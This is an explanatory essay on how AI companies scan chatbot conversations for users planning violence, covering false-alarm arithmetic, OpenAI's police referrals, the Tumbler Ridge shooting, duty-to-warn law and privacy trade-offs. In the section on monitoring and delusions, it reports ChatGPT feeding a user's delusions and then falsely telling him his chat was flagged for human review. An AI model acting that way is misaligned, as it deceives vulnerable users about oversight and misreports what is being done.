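OpenAI reported in February 2026 that 900 million people use ChatGPT each week. Suppose that 90 of them, or one in ten million, will commit serious violence in the coming year. A scan with a sensitivity of 99% and a specificity of 99.9% would catch 89 of the 90, but it would also wrongly flag 0.1% of everyone else, or about 900,000 people. Only about one in 10,000 flagged users would be dangerous.

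OxMIV, the tool that researchers tested on Swedish patients, was much less accurate than this imaginary scan, yet 11% of the patients it flagged went on to offend. Its flags were more often correct because about 1% of all the patients tested were violent within a year, whereas the people the scan is meant to find are 100,000 times rarer.

OpenAI made a similar point in a footnote to its estimate that 0.07% of weekly users show possible signs of psychosis or mania, comparing the search for such conversations to testing for a rare disease. If one person in 10,000 has the disease, even a highly accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones. If the hypothetical scan were used as that test, only about 9% of the people it flagged would be ill. Violent users in the scan example are a thousand times rarer than people with that disease.

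Cutting the number of false alarms would mean missing more attackers. A stricter scan might wrongly flag only one harmless user in 100,000 but catch only 45 of the 90 attackers. It would flag about 9,000 people, of whom one in 200 would be dangerous. For a scan to catch 89 of the 90 attackers and for half of the people it flagged to be dangerous, it could wrongly flag only one harmless user in ten million.

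The figure of 90 is invented, and it is much too low if serious violence includes every killing. The crude estimates given earlier were that ChatGPT users with psychosis commit about 60 to 360 homicides a year, and people without psychosis commit most homicides. If there were 9,000 violent users instead of 90, about one flagged user in 100 would be dangerous. But many killers act on impulse or never mention their plans to a chatbot, so no scan of conversations could catch 99% of them.

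The example also assumes a single scan, but a company has to keep scanning. If the scan wrongly flagged a random 0.1% of users every week, it would flag about 46 million harmless people over a year. The real total would probably be lower, because the scan would keep flagging the same people, such as crime novelists. The same arithmetic applies to any other developer that scans for violence, since a company with a tenth of the users would have a tenth of both the false alarms and the attackers to find.

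### What human review adds and what it costs

Human reviewers can remove most of the false alarms. Suppose they refer 90% of the dangerous users they see, and only 1% of the harmless ones, to investigators, who then screen those users with the same accuracy.

| Stage (hypothetical) | Dangerous users remaining | Harmless users remaining | Share who are dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the scan | 90 | About 900 million | 1 in 10 million |
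| After the scan | 89 | About 900,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| After human review | 80 | About 9,000 | 1 in 113 |
| After investigation | 72 | About 90 | 44% |

Nearly half of the people still flagged at the end are dangerous, but 18 of the 90 attackers have been missed. The error rates are also optimistic, because they assume that human reviewers and the scan are not misled by the same things, when a realistic story about a murder might mislead both.

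If each review took ten minutes, 900,000 reviews would take 150,000 hours, which is a year's work for about 100 people. If the scan produced that many flags every week, OpenAI would need more than 5,000 reviewers.

Serious cases take much longer to review. About a dozen OpenAI employees discussed one user, Jesse Van Rootselaar, who had described scenes of gun violence over several days in June 2025, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised by The Decoder. Van Rootselaar later became the suspect in the Tumbler Ridge shooting. If a dozen people spent an hour on each of the roughly 9,000 cases that reach investigators in the example, the work would require another 70 full-time staff.

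In an earlier account of its safeguards, OpenAI said "a small team" reviewed the conversations of users who were planning to harm others. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a "tiny group" that has to go through millions of messages and "cannot keep up". Twenty reviewers would need five years to read the 900,000 conversations in the example. A warning about an attack planned for the weekend is useless by then, and a manic user's state of mind can change within days. A company with too few reviewers can avoid a backlog by setting the scan to flag fewer conversations, but it will then miss more dangerous users.

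Review also reduces users' privacy. A worker whom the Pulitzer Center calls Sarah felt as though she read people's diaries for a living. OpenAI limits what reviewers can see and requires them to keep it confidential. It has said it plans to encrypt messages so that even its own staff cannot read them, while automated systems pass only serious risks to a small, vetted team. Under that plan, a false alarm would expose a conversation that the user had good reason to think was private.

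### The 200 referrals

On 30 October 2026 OpenAI announced that it had made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement between July and September. Rijo (2026) points out in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* that the company did not say how many users it had flagged, which countries the referrals went to, how many led to arrests or how the total compared with earlier quarters. OpenAI also did not say how many of the users seemed to be psychotic.

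Without the number of people flagged, nobody outside OpenAI can tell how selective the process is. The company referred about one in 4,500 of them if it flagged 900,000 that quarter, but one in ten if it flagged 2,000. Even the number flagged would not show whether OpenAI referred the right people. That depends on how many of the 200 were dangerous and how many dangerous users the company never referred. Both are hard to establish even with full access to the records, because if the police visit a man and he attacks nobody, they may have prevented an attack, or he may never have meant to carry one out.

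OpenAI says that the referrals are helping to disrupt violent plots, and it links to two news reports as evidence. Rijo summarises one of them, about a 36-year-old farmer in Brazil who allegedly talked to ChatGPT over two months about killing his son, aged eight, and attacking the police. OpenAI told the FBI, which passed the information to Brazil's Ministry of Justice. The authorities held him for 54 days, then released him on 13 August with an electronic bracelet and an order to stay away from his son. His lawyer says that he is not guilty and that OpenAI handed over only his messages, without ChatGPT's replies. The replies could show whether the chatbot had encouraged him or he was making up a story with it.

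His detention began in June, 54 days before 13 August, so this referral cannot be one of the 200 from the third quarter. The other report is about a cyberstalking case in Florida. Even if both cases came from that quarter, they would be little evidence of how accurate the 200 referrals were, because OpenAI chose them.

OpenAI publishes more exact figures on other subjects. Its *Trust & transparency* page counts 28 emergency requests for user data in the first half of 2026, but these came from governments, so they are not referrals. It also counts 126,597 reports to the American clearing house for child exploitation in the same six months. That number can be so large partly because software can recognise a copy of a known image with very few mistakes, whereas an intention to hurt someone has no fixed form that software could match.

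OpenAI has promised to publish a Community Safety Report containing "relevant data" every six months, starting in early 2027. According to Rijo, the company has not committed to publishing the number of accounts it bans or chats it ends. Figures for each stage of the process, including how many flagged users the reviewers cleared, would be much more informative than another total of referrals.

### Why signs of psychosis are a poor filter

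If a company narrowed the search by first looking for users who seem psychotic, it would miss nearly all of the 90 dangerous users in the example. At OpenAI's estimate of 0.07%, that group would be about 630,000 people in a given week. Even if psychosis made someone 20 times as likely to commit serious violence, which is close to the odds ratio that Fazel and colleagues found for homicide, only about one of the 90 would be among the 630,000.

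OpenAI has not disclosed how it detects delusions in conversations, according to the Observer's investigation *AI Psychosis*. Even members of its expert council on wellbeing don't know how it made its estimate.

The same investigation describes Jim, a 51-year-old sign-maker from the west of England who became convinced that Grok was alive. He stopped sleeping and talked manically. Over several weeks his family called paramedics and took him to different hospitals, which sent him home each time. Finally, he damaged a neighbour's property, rang the police and begged them to take him to jail, because he was desperate for someone to assess him. A scan for psychosis might well have flagged Jim, but he needed a psychiatrist, and nothing in the account suggests he wanted to hurt anybody.

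Repeated threats against a named person would be a better signal than strange beliefs, though a scan for threats could still miss someone like Hourican, who armed himself because he expected to be attacked.

Monitoring can also become part of a delusion. Some users believe that the company behind their chatbot is watching them, and a scan makes this partly true. Chatbots have made matters worse by inventing human reviews. After a user called Brooks realised that ChatGPT had been feeding his delusions, it told him that his conversation had been "marked for human review as a high-severity incident". Fortune (2025) reports that this was false. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who analysed the chats, found it "very disturbing". A frightened user could take such a message as proof of surveillance, and a user who wanted help could wait for a review that would not happen.

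People read some conversations for reasons unrelated to safety. *Inside ‘Project Lily’* (Cox, 2026) uses leaked documents to describe a separate programme in which workers read users' prompts to improve OpenAI's models, so a psychiatrist can't truthfully reassure a patient that nobody ever reads his chats.

### Milder responses

An alarm that is right once in 10,000 times may still justify a slightly less detailed answer. In October 2026 OpenAI announced several measures of this kind, to begin rolling out within weeks. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026), ChatGPT will be more guarded with information that could be misused when a user's recent chats contain warning signs of violence. ChatGPT will also be able to end a chat if the user seems fixated on violence or on seriously harming someone, and OpenAI may temporarily pause the account if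 this happens several times. The company has not defined the warning signs.

More guarded answers do the least damage when the alarm is false, and most harmless users would probably never notice them. They help only if the dangerous user can't easily get the information elsewhere. ChatGPT could refuse to tell Martin when night-shift workers get home, but he could learn when his neighbour does by listening for footsteps on the stairs.

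Ending a chat is harder on someone who is deluded. Morrin and his co-authors compared an abrupt refusal to a therapist walking out, and a user with nobody else to talk to at three in the morning might feel it that way. But ending the chat could also interrupt an all-night conversation that was making him more certain that he had enemies. OpenAI says it is working with experts in mental health and violence prevention on when to step in, but it has not published results showing which effect is more common.

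Pausing an account could be dangerous for a user who loves the chatbot. Taylor ran at police officers after coming to believe that OpenAI had killed Juliet, and someone in his state could see a pause as an attack on a companion. The user might also switch to another company's chatbot. That company would have no record of the earlier warning signs, and OpenAI could no longer see whether he was becoming more dangerous.

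Some of the new limits avoid false alarms because they apply to everyone. ChatGPT will give less detail about past mass attacks and will not reconstruct them, whatever the user's reason for asking. People can still ask how an attack affected its victims or how to spot warning signs (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT’s limits on weapons and past mass attacks*). Historians and journalists will lose useful detail, but no one comes under suspicion. These limits will do little about violence by people with psychosis, because the victim is usually someone they know and the attacker seldom needs to study past mass attacks. Teenagers will also get less practical information about weapons, even if they show no sign of violent intent. That rule depends on software that estimates a user's age and will sometimes mistake an adult for a teenager, though the adult can correct the error by proving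 their age.

A company can also alert someone who knows the user. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes an optional feature that lets adults nominate a friend, relative or carer. OpenAI may notify this person if its automated systems and trained reviewers detect a serious concern. The alert is meant to get support for the user, but a relative could also find out things that matter to other people's safety, such as whether the user has stopped taking medication or put a hammer by the door. Users have to set this up while they are well enough to want it, and may later come to fear the person they chose. If Soelberg had nominated his mother, an alert might have warned her that he was ill, but it might also have strengthened his belief that she was monitoring him.

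## When a company should report a user to the police

A relative can persuade someone to see a doctor but cannot search a house or take away a gun. A company that wants this done has to make a law-enforcement referral, which means reporting a user to the police on its own initiative. In June 2025, OpenAI considered making one about a 17-year-old in Canada but decided against it.

### The Tumbler Ridge case

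OpenAI's automated system flagged the ChatGPT account of Jesse Van Rootselaar, who lived in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, because she had described scenes of gun violence. *The Tumbler Ridge Shooting and Canada's AI Accountability Gap* (Giansante, 2026) reports that some employees urged the company to alert the Canadian police. Company leaders decided the case did not meet the threshold of "credible and imminent" risk of physical harm (Mother Jones, 2026). OpenAI closed the account but did not contact the police.

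She then used a second account, which OpenAI's system for catching returning banned users missed. O'Leary (2026), an OpenAI vice-president, told Canada's AI minister in a letter that the company found this account only after the user's name became public. *OpenAI Just Published an Absolutely Bizarre Blog Post* (Dupré, 2026) reports that OpenAI's customer service has encouraged banned users to open new accounts.

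On 10 February 2026 Van Rootselaar, by then 18, shot dead her mother and her 11-year-old half-brother at home. She drove to her former school, killed five pupils and an education assistant, and then killed herself. Another 27 people needed treatment for injuries.

In October, US prosecutors charged a man in Washington state, James Bryant, with conspiring with her. They allege the two discussed preparations online from November 2025, and that in January she asked whether he would report her if she attacked the school instead of a shopping mall. He allegedly tried to talk her out of it but never called the police. If the allegations are accurate, she settled on the school about seven months after OpenAI closed her first account, so her June conversations may have contained no firm target or date.

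In a letter that the local news site Tumbler RidgeLines (2026) published on 24 April, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that he was "deeply sorry that we did not alert law enforcement". British Columbia's premier, David Eby, called the apology "necessary, and yet grossly insufficient", DW reports.

### What is known of her mental health

DW reports that police had visited Van Rootselaar's home several times in response to mental health calls, and had sometimes taken her to hospital for assessment under the province's Mental Health Act. The last visit was in spring 2025, shortly before OpenAI closed her account. She had spent weeks in treatment in 2023. She wrote online that she had "a complete break from reality" after taking psilocybin mushrooms that October. She also said there that she took antidepressants and antipsychotics for attention-deficit hyperactivity disorder and obsessive-compulsive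 disorder.

This does not show that she was psychotic when she wrote to ChatGPT or when she attacked the school. Psychotic symptoms caused by a drug often pass within days, and doctors prescribe antipsychotics for several conditions besides psychosis. Nobody has published a diagnosis of a psychotic disorder, and the police have not announced a motive. According to the US complaint against Bryant, she was angry and suicidal and felt mistreated, all of which can happen without a delusion. A coroner's inquest will examine AI's role, how she got the weapons and whether remote areas have enough mental health services, according to JURIST's *British Columbia chief coroner orders inquest into Tumbler Ridge mass shooting* (2026).

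A scan for signs of psychosis might have missed her, since no published account says that she expressed delusions to ChatGPT. OpenAI's system flagged her because she wrote about shooting people. Knowing her psychiatric history would not have helped OpenAI much either, because many harmless people have a similar one, and the police knew hers but could not tell from it what she was going to do.

The police might have made better use of the June conversations than OpenAI could. Global News (2026) reports that they had seized guns from the family home and later returned them after a successful court petition. A relative said the guns came back only about a month before the attack. If so, a report in June 2025 would have gone to officers who still held the guns and had recently been called to the house, and they could have used it to oppose the petition. It is much less certain that this would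 have prevented the attack. Police said in February that they had never seized the main weapon used at the school, but a court filing in November claims they had seized it and returned it.

### How OpenAI's threshold changed

In her letter of 26 February, O'Leary wrote that OpenAI had made its referral criteria "more flexible" with help from mental health, behavioural and law enforcement experts. A user may be about to commit violence without telling ChatGPT the target, means or timing, so reviewers no longer need all three to make a referral. She wrote that if OpenAI discovered the June 2025 account now, it would refer it. OpenAI still requires the risk to be "imminent and credible", and repeated this in April.

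It's unclear what "imminent" means under this policy. Van Rootselaar attacked eight months after the ban. If her June conversations would now count as evidence of an imminent risk, either the word covers dangers that are many months away or OpenAI is judging the case with hindsight. The company could clarify this by publishing a few anonymised examples of cases that do and don't count as imminent.

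O'Leary also wrote that the work with experts had begun "several months ago". OpenAI may therefore have been revising its criteria before the attack without rechecking accounts it had already closed. In March the AI minister, Evan Solomon, asked Altman to reassess every message OpenAI had flagged in the previous year (Osman, *Ottawa demands OpenAI revisit ChatGPT messages flagged for safety reasons*, 2026). By April Canada's AI safety institute had access to the company's protocols and was writing a report on them (meadowlakeNOW, *Minister says AI safety institute now looking at OpenAI protocols*, 2026).

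A looser test also sends the police to more harmless people. In the earlier scan example, investigators received 80 dangerous users and about 9,000 harmless ones, and referred 72 of the dangerous users and 90 of the harmless ones. If a looser test led them to refer 95% of the dangerous users and 5% of the harmless ones, they would catch four more dangerous users, 76 in all, but would report 450 harmless people instead of 90. Only about one referral in seven would be correct, compared with nearly half before.

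### Anthropic's two referrals

Anthropic reported two Claude users to the police within about six weeks in 2026. Brinsa (2026), in *Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can*, reconstructs the cases from press accounts. In one case, on a Friday in August, a user claimed to have bought an AR-15 rifle and named Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as his target. The company reported him to the San Francisco police the following Tuesday morning and banned him. He said he had been joking, and by early September the police had not arrested him.

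The second user, a 30-year-old woman in Florida, told Claude that she would shoot up the local sheriff's office. The next night she wrote that she had a new gun. Automated monitoring flagged the messages, human reviewers read them, and Anthropic reported her. Deputies arrested her at home, and she faces a felony charge. According to the sheriff, she told investigators that she used Claude as a diary.

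Both users named a target and a weapon, so these decisions were easier than the one OpenAI faced in June 2025. Neither account describes the user as psychotic. Four days is a long time to wait if someone really has bought a rifle and chosen a victim, though the threat turned out to be less urgent than it looked. Anthropic also had its own interest in the first case, because the threat was against its staff.

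Brinsa objects that Anthropic's policies allow it to report users but do not specify who decides, how quickly or by what standard, or what happens to conversations that do not meet that standard. He does not argue that Anthropic should have kept quiet. OpenAI has published somewhat more detail, but an outsider could not predict from its wording which users it will report.

### What the law asks of therapists

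The lawsuits over Tumbler Ridge rely heavily on a case that began with a killing in 1969. Prosenjit Poddar, a student at the University of California, Berkeley, told a university psychologist that he meant to kill a young woman. He did not name her, but she was easy to identify. The psychologist believed he had paranoid schizophrenia and asked the campus police to detain him. Officers questioned Poddar, found him rational and let him go, and he never returned to therapy. Two months later he killed the woman, Tatiana Tarasoff, whom nobody had warned.

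In *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976), the California Supreme Court held that a therapist who knows, or by professional standards should know, that a patient poses a serious danger of violence to someone must take reasonable care to protect that person. This obligation is the best-known form of the duty to warn, a legal duty to alert a potential victim or the authorities to a threat. The therapist might warn the victim, call the police or take some other step, depending on the circumstances.

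California's legislature later narrowed the rule. A therapist is liable for failing to protect someone only if the patient has communicated a serious threat of physical violence against a reasonably identifiable victim. The therapist can meet this duty by making reasonable efforts to tell both the victim and the police. In 1980 the state's Supreme Court also found no duty to warn where a young offender had threatened to kill an unspecified child in his neighbourhood. Other states have different rules, and some allow therapists to warn but do not require it.

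These conditions would exclude many of the delusional users described earlier. Chail told a chatbot that he wanted to kill an identifiable person, the Queen. But in his public chats, Soelberg accused his mother of trying to poison him and did not threaten her, so under the narrower rule even a therapist who had read them might have had no duty to act. Martin, the invented patient who is furious with his neighbour, is another borderline case.

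| Standard | What it requires | Would Martin's chats meet it? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI in June 2025 | Credible and imminent planning | Probably not, because he never states a plan |
| OpenAI now | Imminent and credible risk, even without a stated target, means or timing | Possibly, if he mentioned the hammer and reviewers connected it with the neighbour's working hours |
| Anthropic | No published threshold | Nobody outside the company can tell |
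| California therapists | A serious threat against a reasonably identifiable victim | Probably not, because he fears the neighbour but has not threatened him |

### Whether the duty should cover AI companies

Supporters of a legal duty to report point out that OpenAI's staff had read the conversations and were worried enough to debate calling the police, while the people at risk had no way of knowing about the danger. Giansante notes that banks have to report suspected money laundering and that health professionals have reporting duties when a patient poses a serious threat. A company that sets its own threshold and faces no penalty for getting it wrong has little reason to report anyone.

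But a chatbot company knows much less about its users than a therapist knows about a patient. Banks are an imperfect comparison too, because they report to a financial intelligence agency that analyses the information, whereas a report of violence can bring armed officers to someone's door the same day.

A badly designed duty could also discourage companies from looking for dangerous users. Jeong (2026), a South Korean lawyer writing for the news site iNews24, observes that a company that screens conversations may face more liability than one that doesn't. Such a company might stop screening, or protect itself by reporting nearly everyone it flags. Lawmakers could limit both problems by requiring a reasonable system for finding threats, confining the duty to cases that a trained reviewer has judged serious, and protecting companies that make a careful decision in good faith.

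Jeong also distinguishes whether OpenAI's employees followed its policy from whether the policy was careful enough, two questions that the company's public statements tend to conflate. OpenAI says the June account did not meet its internal threshold, but that shows only that employees may have followed the policy. A court would still have to decide the second question.

### The lawsuits

By late September, 38 lawsuits over the Tumbler Ridge shooting had reached the federal court in northern California, according to *B.C. sues OpenAI* (Parminder Kumar Sharma, 2026). Families filed seven in April, and survivors and others filed 30 on 2 September. The survivors allege that OpenAI made a "conscious decision" not to warn the authorities, according to *OpenAI faces new lawsuits linked to Tumbler Ridge mass shooting* (The Straits Times, 2026). British Columbia and the local school board sued on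 21 September. The province wants OpenAI to pay for policing, health care and a new school, and wants the court to order the company to change how it handles conversations that could lead to violence (*OpenAI Knew of Alarming Chats Before Tumbler Ridge Shooting*, Tech Times UK, 2026).

The province alleges that OpenAI's reviewers identified a credible risk and recommended telling the police, and that the company's leaders overruled them. According to Jeong, OpenAI denies that a particular executive took part in the decision. The failure to warn is one of the province's eight claims. The province also alleges that OpenAI let a user it had banned for violent misuse back onto ChatGPT, publicly promised to refer threats and then did so carelessly, designed ChatGPT defectively, and aided and abetted the attack. A court could reject the comparison with therapists and still find OpenAI liable on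 one of the other claims.

*OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits* (Weichel, 2026) reports that OpenAI first asked for the cases to be heard in British Columbia, where most of the witnesses and records are. The location could affect the outcome because *Tarasoff* does not bind Canadian courts.

On 7 December OpenAI asked the court to dismiss the lawsuits, arguing that it had no legal duty to alert the police. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Moves to Dismiss Tumbler Ridge Lawsuits* (2026), the company argued that it does not have the "special duty to warn" that a psychotherapist has when a patient threatens an identifiable person. OpenAI also said that ChatGPT had refused Van Rootselaar's prompts more than 1,800 times and recommended professional help more than 500 times.

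Those numbers help OpenAI answer the claim that ChatGPT encouraged her, but they may weaken its defence on the failure to warn, because a user whose prompts have been refused 1,800 times is not hard to notice. Some of the refusals must have come after the June ban, since OpenAI describes her reaction to updates it made in the autumn. By OpenAI's own description, a person it had banned for violent content was still making requests that ChatGPT refused, and nobody connected her two accounts.

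The court has not ruled on whether OpenAI had a duty to warn. On 3 December, Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley rejected a request to keep all the chats in the filings secret and allowed only narrow redactions, such as instructions for making weapons. The complete logs remain under dispute. They would show how specific the June conversations were, which is important to both sides.

### What reporting laws require

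In May 2026, Giansante found that Canada had no clear legal framework requiring AI companies to report dangerous users. Ministers had threatened to regulate if OpenAI did not change its practices. Owen and Hayes (2026), in *Scoping AI Chatbots into a revised Online Harms Act*, urged the government to bring chatbots under a new version of its online safety bill. In September, British Columbia's attorney general was still asking federal ministers to amend the Criminal Code, according to P. K. Sharma's briefing.

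Article 18 of the European Union's Digital Services Act requires hosting services, which store information for their users, to inform the authorities promptly if they become aware of information suggesting a crime that threatens someone's life or safety. It does not require companies to look for such information. It is unclear whether a private conversation with a chatbot counts as hosting. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents to regulators, which is different from reporting a user to the police.

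US federal law requires online services to report child sexual abuse material they find, but does not require them to report threats of violence. California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, requires operators of companion chatbots to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts. It does not require them to tell the police about a user who threatens someone else.

A company can also break the law by reporting too readily. Jeong writes that South Korea does not require private platforms to report plans for ordinary violent crimes, and that a company that volunteers a user's messages may have to show that someone's life or safety was in urgent danger. In the United States, OpenAI cited the Stored Communications Act, which restricts when some services may disclose private messages, in arguing that Van Rootselaar's chats should be sealed. Corley found that OpenAI had not shown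 that the Act applied to ChatGPT. If it does not apply, what people confide to a chatbot has less protection than an email to a friend.

### Privacy and false reports

Geist (2026), in *More Transparency Not Police Reporting*, makes the main privacy argument against a reporting law. A duty to report would be hard to limit to chatbot companies, because people also write private things in emails, text messages and documents stored online. If the threshold for reporting were low, companies would watch users more closely and police would investigate innocent people. Geist accepts that reporting Van Rootselaar would have been better than only banning her, but thinks OpenAI should be judged on whether it followed a sound process. He would require companies to publish their reporting thresholds and the number of users they report each year.

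Publishing the rules would help outsiders check them, but it wouldn't oblige a company to change them. If OpenAI had published its threshold in 2024, Canadians could have objected that it was too high, but the company could have kept it. A few dangerous users might also learn from a published rule what to leave out of their messages, but that risk seems small if the rule describes kinds of evidence rather than the exact words that trigger a scan.

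Anthropic's two cases show how much harm a mistaken report can do and how hard it is to tell that a report was mistaken. The man who said he was joking lost his account and had to explain himself to the press. The woman was detained for a time, and she may have been telling the truth when she said she was keeping a diary. But someone who had been serious would have the same reason to say these things once the police arrived. The police could judge better if companies always sent them the chatbot's replies as well.

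### People who stop asking for help

Someone who fears a visit from the police may stop telling a chatbot, or a doctor, about violent thoughts. The best evidence comes from therapists' duty to warn about dangerous patients. In 2014 the economist Griffin Edwards compared homicide rates in US states before and after they imposed this duty, and estimated that making it mandatory raised homicides by about 5%. Patients may have kept their thoughts to themselves, or therapists may have avoided dangerous patients. This is only one study, and many other things affect a state's homicide rate, but it is a good reason to doubt that more reporting always reduces violence.

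Chatbot users can leave more easily than patients. OpenAI says that after its updates in autumn 2025, Van Rootselaar complained about ChatGPT's cautious answers, wrote that she would use another AI model, and cut her use by more than 90%. OpenAI makes this claim as a defendant, and Van Rootselaar was reacting to the answers, not to the threat of a police report. Still, it suggests that some users leave when they meet resistance.

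Referrals are very rare, which should limit the effect on other users. OpenAI made about 200 in three months, or one for every 4.5 million weekly users. But people don't judge the risk from such figures, and a headline about a woman arrested over her "diary" may frighten far more users than the company ever reports. A paranoid user is especially likely to think the police are coming. ChatGPT could tell users plainly that OpenAI reports only serious threats to others, and that talking about voices, strange beliefs or suicidal thoughts will not by itself lead to a police report, provided the company follows that rule.

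### When the police meet someone who is psychotic

A police visit can also cause the violence it is meant to prevent. An officer may shout orders that a psychotic person cannot follow, or may look like part of the plot the person fears. Police in Florida shot Alexander Taylor dead when he ran at them with a knife. About one in five people killed in the fatal US police shootings counted by the *Washington Post* had shown signs of mental illness. That figure does not give the risk of an ordinary visit, because nobody counts all the visits that end peacefully.

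Most police visits over someone's mental health probably end without violence. Canadian police went to Van Rootselaar's home repeatedly over her mental health and took her to hospital without anyone being killed. According to Global News, British Columbia's law allows a hospital to hold someone for up to 48 hours for assessment once a doctor or nurse has completed a certificate. For a person who refuses all treatment, the police may be the quickest way to a psychiatrist. The danger of a police visit also varies by country, since British officers, for instance, do not usually carry guns.

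A company can make a police visit safer by passing on what it knows about the person's state of mind. If it reported Martin's conversations to the police, officers would need to know that he thinks his neighbour is attacking him, that he may have a hammer by the door, and that he might mistake them for attackers. Those details would let them bring a clinician and keep their distance. The company should describe what Martin wrote and leave the diagnosis to someone who has met him.

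Together, the objections favour a narrow rule. A company has good reason to call the police when a user threatens a particular person or place and also has a weapon, is preparing an attack or can easily reach the target, even if the user has given no date. Repeated, detailed descriptions of shooting people deserve careful review and could justify a report if there are other signs of danger. A delusion, a diagnosis or a romantic relationship with a chatbot should not be enough alone to justify a report.

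### Who else can be told

Parents can be the right people to alert when the user is a teenager. OpenAI lets parents link their account to their child's. Parents cannot read the conversations, but if OpenAI's systems and reviewers detect signs of acute distress, the company may send them an email, text or app notification with only the information they need to keep the child safe. Such alerts might help users like the 13-year-old girl in west London whose parents found three months of chatbot messages after she fell ill, provided that the chatbot offers them and the parents have switched them on.

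The alerts came too late for Van Rootselaar, because OpenAI introduced them in autumn 2025, after it had banned her and she had turned 18. If they had existed in June, OpenAI might have sent one to her mother, who could have locked up or removed any guns in the house. But her mother was one of the people she killed, so an alert might have put her mother in more danger if Van Rootselaar had found out.

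For adults, the equivalent is ChatGPT's trusted contact, a person the user nominates to receive an alert. It suits people who know they have been ill before, such as a patient writing a relapse plan with a clinical team, because they can choose someone who knows their early warning signs and how to reach their doctor. It is of little use to someone in a first episode, who has no reason to set it up, or to someone who has cut off everyone they would have chosen. A contact who learns of a threat to a third person may still have to call the police, and will have less information than the company had.

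Mobile crisis teams, usually a mental health worker with a paramedic or nurse, respond to people in distress in place of the police. They would suit somebody like Jim, the sign-maker who believed that Grok was alive. Thomas Dee and Jaymes Pyne found in 2022 that reports of minor crimes fell by about a third in areas of Denver where such a team answered some emergency calls, but they found no clear effect on violent crime. The Denver team did not go to calls involving weapons, so it could not have gone alone to a man with a hammer, but a clinician could go with the police.

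An AI company usually cannot send such a team, because it may not know where the user is and many places have no team. ChatGPT can show the number of a local crisis line, but the user has to make the call. O'Leary promised the Canadian government that OpenAI would make these suggestions more specific to the user's region. In a remote town like Tumbler Ridge, a police officer may be the only person who can get to the house that night.
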